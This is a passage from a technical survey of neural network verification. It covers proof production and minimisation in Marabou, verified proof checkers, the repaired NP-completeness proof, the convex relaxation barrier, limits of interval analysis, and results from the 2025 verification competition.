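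Producing the proofs increased Marabou's running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them usually took less time than solving the queries. The true overhead may be higher, because Isac and colleagues switched off the bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce proofs. The proofs also don't cover the step in which Marabou simplifies each query before the search starts, so checking them would not reveal an error in that step.

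### Making the proofs smaller

Memory is a bigger obstacle than time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a proof tree grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of ReLUs. If every UNSAT result had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt.

Much of a typical proof is unnecessary, though, because the solver records every lemma it derives, before it is clear whether the final contradiction will need it. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) work backwards from each leaf and keep only the lemmas that its certificate uses, directly or through other lemmas.

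They can remove more lemmas when a contradiction holds by a margin. In their example, the combined expression must equal 0 but is at most −2. One lemma had lowered an upper bound from 1 to 0. Without it, the expression is at most −1, which still contradicts the requirement, so the proof doesn't need the lemma. The second method in the table below removes as many lemmas as possible from each certificate. The third gives priority to lemmas that depend on many others.

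The table gives the results on 180 ACAS Xu queries, with 16 gigabytes of memory and five hours for each. Proof size is the average number of leaves and lemmas over the UNSAT queries that every version solved.

| Version of Marabou | Proved | Violated | Timeout | Out of memory | Average proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82 | 41 | 0 | 57 | 302,021 |
| Unused lemmas removed | 107 | 44 | 29 | 0 | 59,231 |
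| Also minimised per certificate | 104 | 44 | 21 | 11 | 52,890 |
| Also minimised with priorities | 96 | 44 | 20 | 20 | 53,145 |

The original version ran out of memory on almost a third of the queries, and the 5.7% overhead in running time doesn't reflect these failures. Removing unused lemmas was enough to prevent them. The more elaborate methods made the proofs slightly smaller but finished fewer queries.

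Across six sets of benchmarks, the version with priorities reduced proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 29% to 88%, but increased running time by up to 20%. On networks with seven layers of 250 ReLUs, proofs had taken about 21 minutes to find and 27 to check. Minimising each certificate cut the checking time to less than five minutes.

### Checking the checker

Marabou's own proof checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* notes, so it could in principle make the same kind of error as the solver.

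Desmartin and colleagues therefore wrote a new checker, Imarabou, in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. Imarabou uses exact arithmetic. They also used Imandra to prove that the checker's central step is correct, meaning that if Imarabou accepts a certificate, the linear constraints have no solution. They proved some further results about lemmas and whether the splits cover every case, but had not yet verified the whole program. Imarabou is slower than the C++ checker.

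Another approach is to write proofs in a format that existing checkers can read. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with the SAT solver CaDiCaL and writes proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. An independent program, Carcara, checks them. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it uses exact arithmetic, is much smaller than the verifier and has many users outside neural network verification. The theorem prover Isabelle can also reconstruct Alethe proofs.

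PICID also uses the certificates to speed up the search. In the running example, the certificate for the active leaf depends only on the state of the first ReLU. This gives PICID the same rule that Planet learns, without solving the extra linear programs that Planet needs.

More than 99% of PICID's proofs passed the check. PICID gave a wrong verdict on one query, and the proof check identified the steps that might have caused the error. Isac and colleagues also report that PICID clearly outperformed the existing neural network verifier and SMT solver that produce Alethe proofs. PICID currently supports only ReLU networks, and its proofs, like Marabou's, leave out the initial simplification of the query.

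According to Isac and colleagues, only one checker for neural network proofs has been formally verified. It doesn't support some basic optimisations that verifiers rely on, which limits it to small networks. Most verifiers produce no proofs. The multipliers in α,β-CROWN are variables of a dual linear program, so they could in principle serve as certificates too. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) predicts that results from newer verifiers that give probabilistic guarantees will be harder to check, because this would require formal libraries for probability theory.

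Proof checking could also connect a network's properties to a proof about the larger system that uses it. Vehicle, a language for specifying such properties, can already pass a verifier's results to a theorem prover, which accepts them without checking them. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) proposes, as future work, importing the verifier's proof too, so that the theorem prover Isabelle could check the entire argument.

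## Complete and incomplete methods compared

A complete verifier may need exponential time, and an incomplete one may fail to prove a property that holds. The table lists the main systems by year and gives the largest network in each system's main experiments.

| System | Year | Solver or method | Activation functions | Largest network | Possible verdicts | Source of cost or imprecision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
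| Validity interval analysis | 1994 | simplex, one layer at a time | sigmoid | 5 hidden units | proved, unknown | separate intervals for each unit |
| NeVer | 2010 | SMT solver HySAT | sigmoid | 3 hidden units | proved, violated (may never stop) | number of boxes per unit |
| Bastani's linear programs | 2016 | LP solver | ReLU | CIFAR-10 classifier | violated, none found | covers one linear region |
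| DLV | 2016 | grid search with Z3 | ReLU | 138 million parameters | violated, safe for the changes tested | gaps between grid points |
| Reluplex | 2017 | simplex with ReLU rules | ReLU | 300 ReLUs | proved, violated | case splits |
| Planet | 2017 | SAT solver with linear programs | ReLU, max-pooling | about 1,350 units | proved, violated | case splits |
| MIPVerify | 2017 | MILP solver | ReLU | 107,496 ReLUs | proved, violated | case splits |
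| AI2 | 2018 | zonotopes | ReLU | about 53,000 units | proved, unknown | enclosing shapes at each ReLU |
| ReluVal | 2018 | symbolic intervals, input splitting | ReLU | 1,024 ReLUs | proved, violated | number of inputs |
| DeepPoly | 2019 | bound propagation | ReLU, sigmoid | 88,500 units | proved, unknown | one lower line per ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 2021 | bound propagation, branch and bound | ReLU, sigmoid, many others | 138 million parameters (attempted) | proved, violated | case splits |
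| Marabou 2.0 | 2024 | its own LP engine or Gurobi | more than ten | 5,196 ReLUs | proved, violated | case splits |

Network size alone is a poor measure of a verifier's strength. DLV handled a network with 138 million parameters by checking a small set of points, and nearly all of the 107,496 ReLUs in the network MIPVerify handled were stable. The verdicts in the table assume unlimited time.

### The NP-completeness proof and its repair

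Katz and colleagues proved that verification is hard by showing that a verifier could solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with "or", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. No known algorithm does this in polynomial time for all formulas, so no known algorithm solves every verification problem in polynomial time either.

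The proof turns a formula into a network whose inputs are the variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A negated variable becomes 1 − x. A clause with the three terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

If all three terms are 0, y is 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU returns 0 and y is 1. The network adds up the y values for all n clauses, and the query is whether the sum can equal n. Any input that makes the sum equal n satisfies the formula.

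However, the inputs of a network are real numbers, and a list of linear constraints cannot restrict an input to the two values 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues therefore added a small subnetwork, or gadget, for each input. It computes

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

for a very small ε, and the query requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. They meant this to allow only inputs within ε of 0 or 1. But as Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out, the gadget accepts every input between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.1, for example, the result is 0.1 at both ends of the range and 0 in the middle, and the query allows both.

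This error breaks the proof. If every input is 1/2, every negated variable is also 1/2, so each clause's three terms add up to 3/2 and the clause returns 1. Every 3-SAT formula therefore counts as satisfiable under the printed construction, including contradictory ones.

Sälzer and Lange replace the gadget with

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2

and require the result to be exactly 0. The two ReLUs add up to the distance between x and 1/2, so the result is 0 only if x is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues also published a different repair in a later version of their paper.

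The other half of the proof also had a gap. For a problem to be NP-complete, every "yes" answer must have a short certificate that a program can check quickly. Katz and colleagues proposed the counterexample as the certificate, but did not show a limit on how many digits it needs. Sälzer and Lange use the states of the ReLUs instead. Once these are fixed, the query is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. A solvable linear program with rational coefficients also has a solution of limited length, so their argument supplies the missing limit for counterexamples too. The original theorem was therefore correct.

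They also show that very simple networks are already hard to verify. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, one hidden layer of 2n + m ReLUs is enough to compute

y = Σ_i [ReLU(1/2 − x_i) + ReLU(x_i − 1/2)] − Σ_j ReLU(1 − t_j),

where t_j is the sum of the three terms in clause j and each input lies between 0 and 1. The first sum is at most n/2, and reaches this value only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum then subtracts 1 for each clause that is false. So y can reach n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The problem remains NP-hard if all weights and biases come from a set of just three numbers: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

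Networks built from formulas are also good for testing verifiers for bugs, because their designers know the right answers in advance. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark with 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas of up to 100 variables, each encoded in a single hidden layer.

### Why the cost depends on unstable ReLUs

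The certificate that Sälzer and Lange use also gives a simple algorithm that tries every combination of ReLU states and solves a linear program for each. With ten ReLUs this takes at most 1,024 linear programs, however many inputs the network has. Sälzer and Lange conclude that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

A ReLU that is stable in the region being checked is linear there, so the verifier doesn't have to split it into cases. A network with 100,000 ReLUs, 20 of them unstable, needs at most about a million linear programs, whereas a network with 300 unstable ReLUs may need 2^300. This is why the slowest network to verify in MIPVerify's tests had only 500 ReLUs.

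Determining exactly whether a ReLU is unstable requires solving a verification query about all the layers before it, so verifiers rely on bounds that are quick to compute. If the bounds are loose, a ReLU that never changes state may be treated as unstable, and each such ReLU can double the size of the search. Loose bounds therefore slow down a complete verifier, and they can prevent an incomplete verifier from proving a property that holds.

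### The convex relaxation barrier

Most incomplete verifiers relax each ReLU separately. Planet's triangle is the tightest relaxation of this kind, so once the bounds l and u on each ReLU's input are fixed, no such method can do better than a linear program built from triangles. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, call this limit the *convex relaxation barrier*.

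The name comes from a 2019 paper by Salman and colleagues, who tested how much the limit matters in practice. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the relaxed problem exactly for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The exact solutions did little to close the gap between the robustness that existing fast verifiers could prove and the upper bound given by PGD attacks. The fast verifiers were already close to the best that this kind of relaxation allows.

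The barrier appears even in the running example, where a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x) and the property concerns a − b − x. With x in [−1, 1], the triangles allow this difference to reach 1/2, at x = 0, a = 1/2 and b = 0. The bounds on the ReLUs' inputs are already exact, so they cannot be tightened over the whole region. The cutting planes for single ReLUs add nothing, because each ReLU has only one input.

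What rules out the false point is a constraint on both ReLUs together:

a − b = x.

This is true for every input, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is always x. It is also linear, so a linear program can include it, and the difference is then 0 without any case split. A relaxation that uses constraints like this is called a *multi-neuron relaxation*.

Useful constraints are hard to find in a large network. A network with 300 ReLUs has 44,850 pairs of ReLUs and nearly 4.5 million groups of three. According to Shmuel and Katz, some existing methods compute such constraints for every ReLU and others solve MILPs to find them, but both approaches may scale poorly. Another kind of method works only after the verifier has begun to split.

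Shmuel and Katz compute multi-neuron constraints for only a small set of ReLUs. They choose them with the rules that branch-and-bound verifiers use to pick the next ReLU to split. Those rules look for ReLUs whose individual relaxation is too loose, so the same ReLUs are good candidates for a joint constraint. With this method added, Marabou solved 49% more robustness queries about fully connected MNIST networks, and its running time fell by 17%. They compared the method only with other ways of tightening bounds in Marabou, so the result doesn't show how it would perform against verifiers that run on GPUs.

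### What interval analysis cannot prove

Interval arithmetic is much looser than the triangle, but a network could in principle be designed so that intervals are enough. Earlier research had shown that such networks can approximate a wide range of functions. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) that this approach has strict limits.

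A small network illustrates the problem. Let

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which equals 1 − |x|, and let the sign of f be the label. The network labels 0 as positive and both −2 and 2 as negative, and the label changes at −1 and 1. If x can move up to r in either direction from 0, interval arithmetic puts both ReLUs in [0, r] and f in [1 − 2r, 1]. It therefore proves that the label stays positive only if r is below 1/2, although this is true for every r below 1.

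A different network might do better than 1/2, but Mirman and colleagues prove that for a dataset of three points on a line, no ReLU network lets interval analysis prove every correct statement up to the boundaries between labels.

For networks with one hidden layer, the limit applies even to regions well away from the boundaries. Suppose neighboring points are 2 apart and their labels alternate, so that the label could stay the same up to a distance of 1 from each point. Interval analysis can prove robustness at a smaller distance α only if there are fewer than ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points. For α = 1/2, nine points are too many. A network with one hidden layer can always classify such points correctly all the way to the boundaries, so the limit comes from the analysis rather than from what the network can compute.

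These theorems do not apply to tighter methods. In the small network above, the upper sides of the two triangles are (r + x)/2 and (r − x)/2. They add up to r, so f is at least 1 − r, which proves the correct label for every r below 1. DeepPoly and CROWN both use these upper sides, and they need only a few more operations than interval arithmetic for this proof.

### Training networks to be verifiable

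Developers can also train the network to be easier to verify, as in Wong and Kolter's method and DiffAI. Interval arithmetic is popular for this because training constantly recomputes the bounds, and intervals take little time.

Such training lets an incomplete verifier prove more, because the bounds are tighter, and leaves a complete verifier fewer unstable ReLUs to split, as in MIPVerify's tests.

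According to Mirman and colleagues, the best networks for CIFAR-10 in 2021 had a certified accuracy of about 60%, while ordinary networks classified more than 95% of the images correctly. They see their theorems as an explanation for this gap. The three-point theorem explains it only partly, because it concerns proofs that reach right up to a boundary, and a robustness test usually requires less.

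The two percentages also measure different things. Certified accuracy counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly and a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the label. Ordinary accuracy requires only the correct classification. Part of the gap would therefore remain even if training for verifiability did not reduce ordinary accuracy.

Accuracy on unaltered images is a more direct measure of what is lost. The CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs that MIPVerify checked classified only 27% of them correctly. Two vision transformers in the 2025 competition reached 59.78% and 62.21%. Their designers trained both on adversarial examples and added a small penalty based on interval bounds for the second. The second network's higher accuracy doesn't show that the penalty did not reduce accuracy, because that network also had an extra layer and was trained against smaller changes.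 Both networks were very small for transformers, which probably lowered their accuracy too.

Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, used a different kind of training to limit how much channel noise could distort the images a network reconstructs after radio transmission. Their training penalises a large Lipschitz constant, which makes the output less sensitive to the input. For their largest decoder, this lowered an estimate of the constant from 215.6 to 25.5. The provable limit on the average pixel error fell from above 1, which is useless if pixels lie between 0 and 1, to 0.08.

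Le and colleagues also had to choose between changing the network and extending the verifier. Their decoder used a ReLU variant with a small learned slope for negative inputs, which existing tools could not handle. Replacing it with ordinary ReLUs would have reduced image quality by about 2 decibels, so they extended the verifier. For another unsupported layer, they changed the network instead, which reduced quality by at most 0.35 decibels.

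The description of the noise also affected the results. An error in the receiver's estimate of the signal's phase rotates all the transmitted symbols by the same angle. If the verifier gives each symbol its own interval, it must also allow for the symbols rotating independently. With errors of up to 10 degrees, the verifier certified 19 cases using separate intervals and 192 using one shared rotation. In a test with real radios, the largest error Le and colleagues observed was 0.082, below the certified limit of 0.128.

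### Incomplete bounds inside a complete search

The leading verifiers now run bound propagation inside branch and bound, which splits a query into cases. Bound propagation is fast and settles the easy queries in the first pass, but it may be inconclusive on the rest. Splitting makes the verifier complete, though it may be slow.

Kaulen and colleagues report that the best tools in the annual competition seem to be converging on this design, with linear bound propagation on a GPU. The table gives the results for the 2025 regular track, which had 16 benchmarks. NNV and nnenum use *star sets*, which resemble zonotopes but also allow linear constraints on the noise terms.

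| Tool | Method | Score | Proved | Violated | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | SAT-style search with abstraction | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 |
| CORA | zonotopes, splits on inputs and units | 987.2 | 926 | 946 | 2 |
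| NNV | star sets, refined in stages | 796.4 | 747 | 354 | 0 |
| nnenum | star sets with several levels of precision | 740.3 | 810 | 786 | 0 |
| SobolBox | sampling and local optimisation | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 | 55 |

NeuralSAT is the closest in design to Reluplex and Planet. It keeps the DPLL(T) structure of an SMT solver, including learning from conflicts, but its theory solver computes bounds by abstraction. α,β-CROWN now also uses tools from integer programming, such as cutting planes, and it still passes some smaller networks to a MILP solver. Its 2025 version also removes parts of a subproblem that cannot contain a violation. On one set of control problems, this cut the size of the search and the running time by more than half.

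SobolBox is an unsound verifier that samples inputs, improves the most extreme outputs by local optimisation, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Many of its answers were right because many of the properties hold, but its 55 errors show the risk of treating a failed search as a proof.

On each benchmark, the tool with the most points gets a score of 100, and the others get a proportional share. A benchmark with a thousand queries therefore counts no more than one with a few dozen. NNV finished ahead of nnenum because it took part in 15 benchmarks and nnenum in only 11, although nnenum solved almost 500 more queries.

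Whether one verifier dominates depends partly on the scoring rules. Because of rounding, some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but narrowly failed to on another, so Kaulen and colleagues also calculated the scores with a tolerance of one millionth. With this tolerance, α,β-CROWN scored 1,600, the maximum for 16 benchmarks, so it must have had the highest score, alone or jointly, on every benchmark. Under the strict rule it scored less than 1,600, so at least one other tool beat it on at least one benchmark.

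The same ranking may not hold for a new problem. The teams choose their settings for the competition's benchmarks, and Kaulen and colleagues want future editions to reduce this tuning. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. The ranking also depends on the type of query, as the mixed results of Reluplex and Gurobi showed.

The 2026 competition shows a more extreme difference between tools. The results that Ladner and colleagues list for the vision transformers include at least 14 queries that only one tool proved, each in about a second. Such results are hard to check against other tools. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with counterexamples, and warned in 2025 that it might not reveal whether a verifier is unsound.

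A verifier can also work towards the answer from both sides. Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, look for the smallest safety margin in the region, which is negative if the property fails. β-CROWN provides a lower bound on it. For an upper bound, they write the input of each unstable ReLU as

z = p − q, with p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0 and pq = 0.

At least one of p and q must be 0, so p is exactly ReLU(z). For example, if z is −2, then p is 0 and q is 2. This encoding needs no binary variables, but the condition pq = 0 is not linear, so the solver may stop at a point that doesn't have the smallest margin. The point still matches a real computation of the network, so if its margin is negative, it is a counterexample.

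The search stops when either bound settles the question or when the two are close enough. If the bounds on the smallest margin are 0.02 and 0.03, the property holds. If they are −0.001 and 0.004 when the search stops, the question remains open, so Li and colleagues classify their method as incomplete. In their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the method settled nearly all the queries. The time it took to find an upper bound grew polynomially, while the time for a MILP solver grew exponentially with the number of binary variables.

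### Networks still out of reach

The largest network in the 2025 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its queries allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. A query about one pixel leaves most of the network's behaviour fixed, so solving it gives little evidence about robustness to changes across the whole image.

Some other networks in the competition were about half as large as VGG-16 but had few inputs. One benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters and two inputs, and another has image generators with up to 68 million parameters and five inputs. With so few inputs, a verifier can split the input region directly, as ReluVal did for ACAS Xu. A small network can still be difficult to verify if the property covers a large region. The networks in the *cersyve* benchmark have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, but the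 verifier must determine whether a safety condition for a control system holds in every state the system can be in.

Transformers are harder to verify because they contain more kinds of nonlinear operations than ReLU networks. The two vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard operation, with a simpler one. Each pixel could change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image.

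NNV includes a method based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples. This method can handle larger networks and inputs than NNV's star sets, but its guarantees are weaker because they hold only with a certain probability.

Another approach is to verify only a small part of a system. The *safeNLP* benchmark concerns sentences sent to chatbots, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30 numbers. A small network with 128 ReLUs then classifies the sentence, and the verifier checks only this network. For each sentence, the benchmark's designers generated variants with the same meaning, for example by changing words or characters, and drew a box around the resulting points. A proof shows that the small network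 gives every point in the box the right label. It doesn't cover the language model, which might place a new variant of the sentence outside the box.
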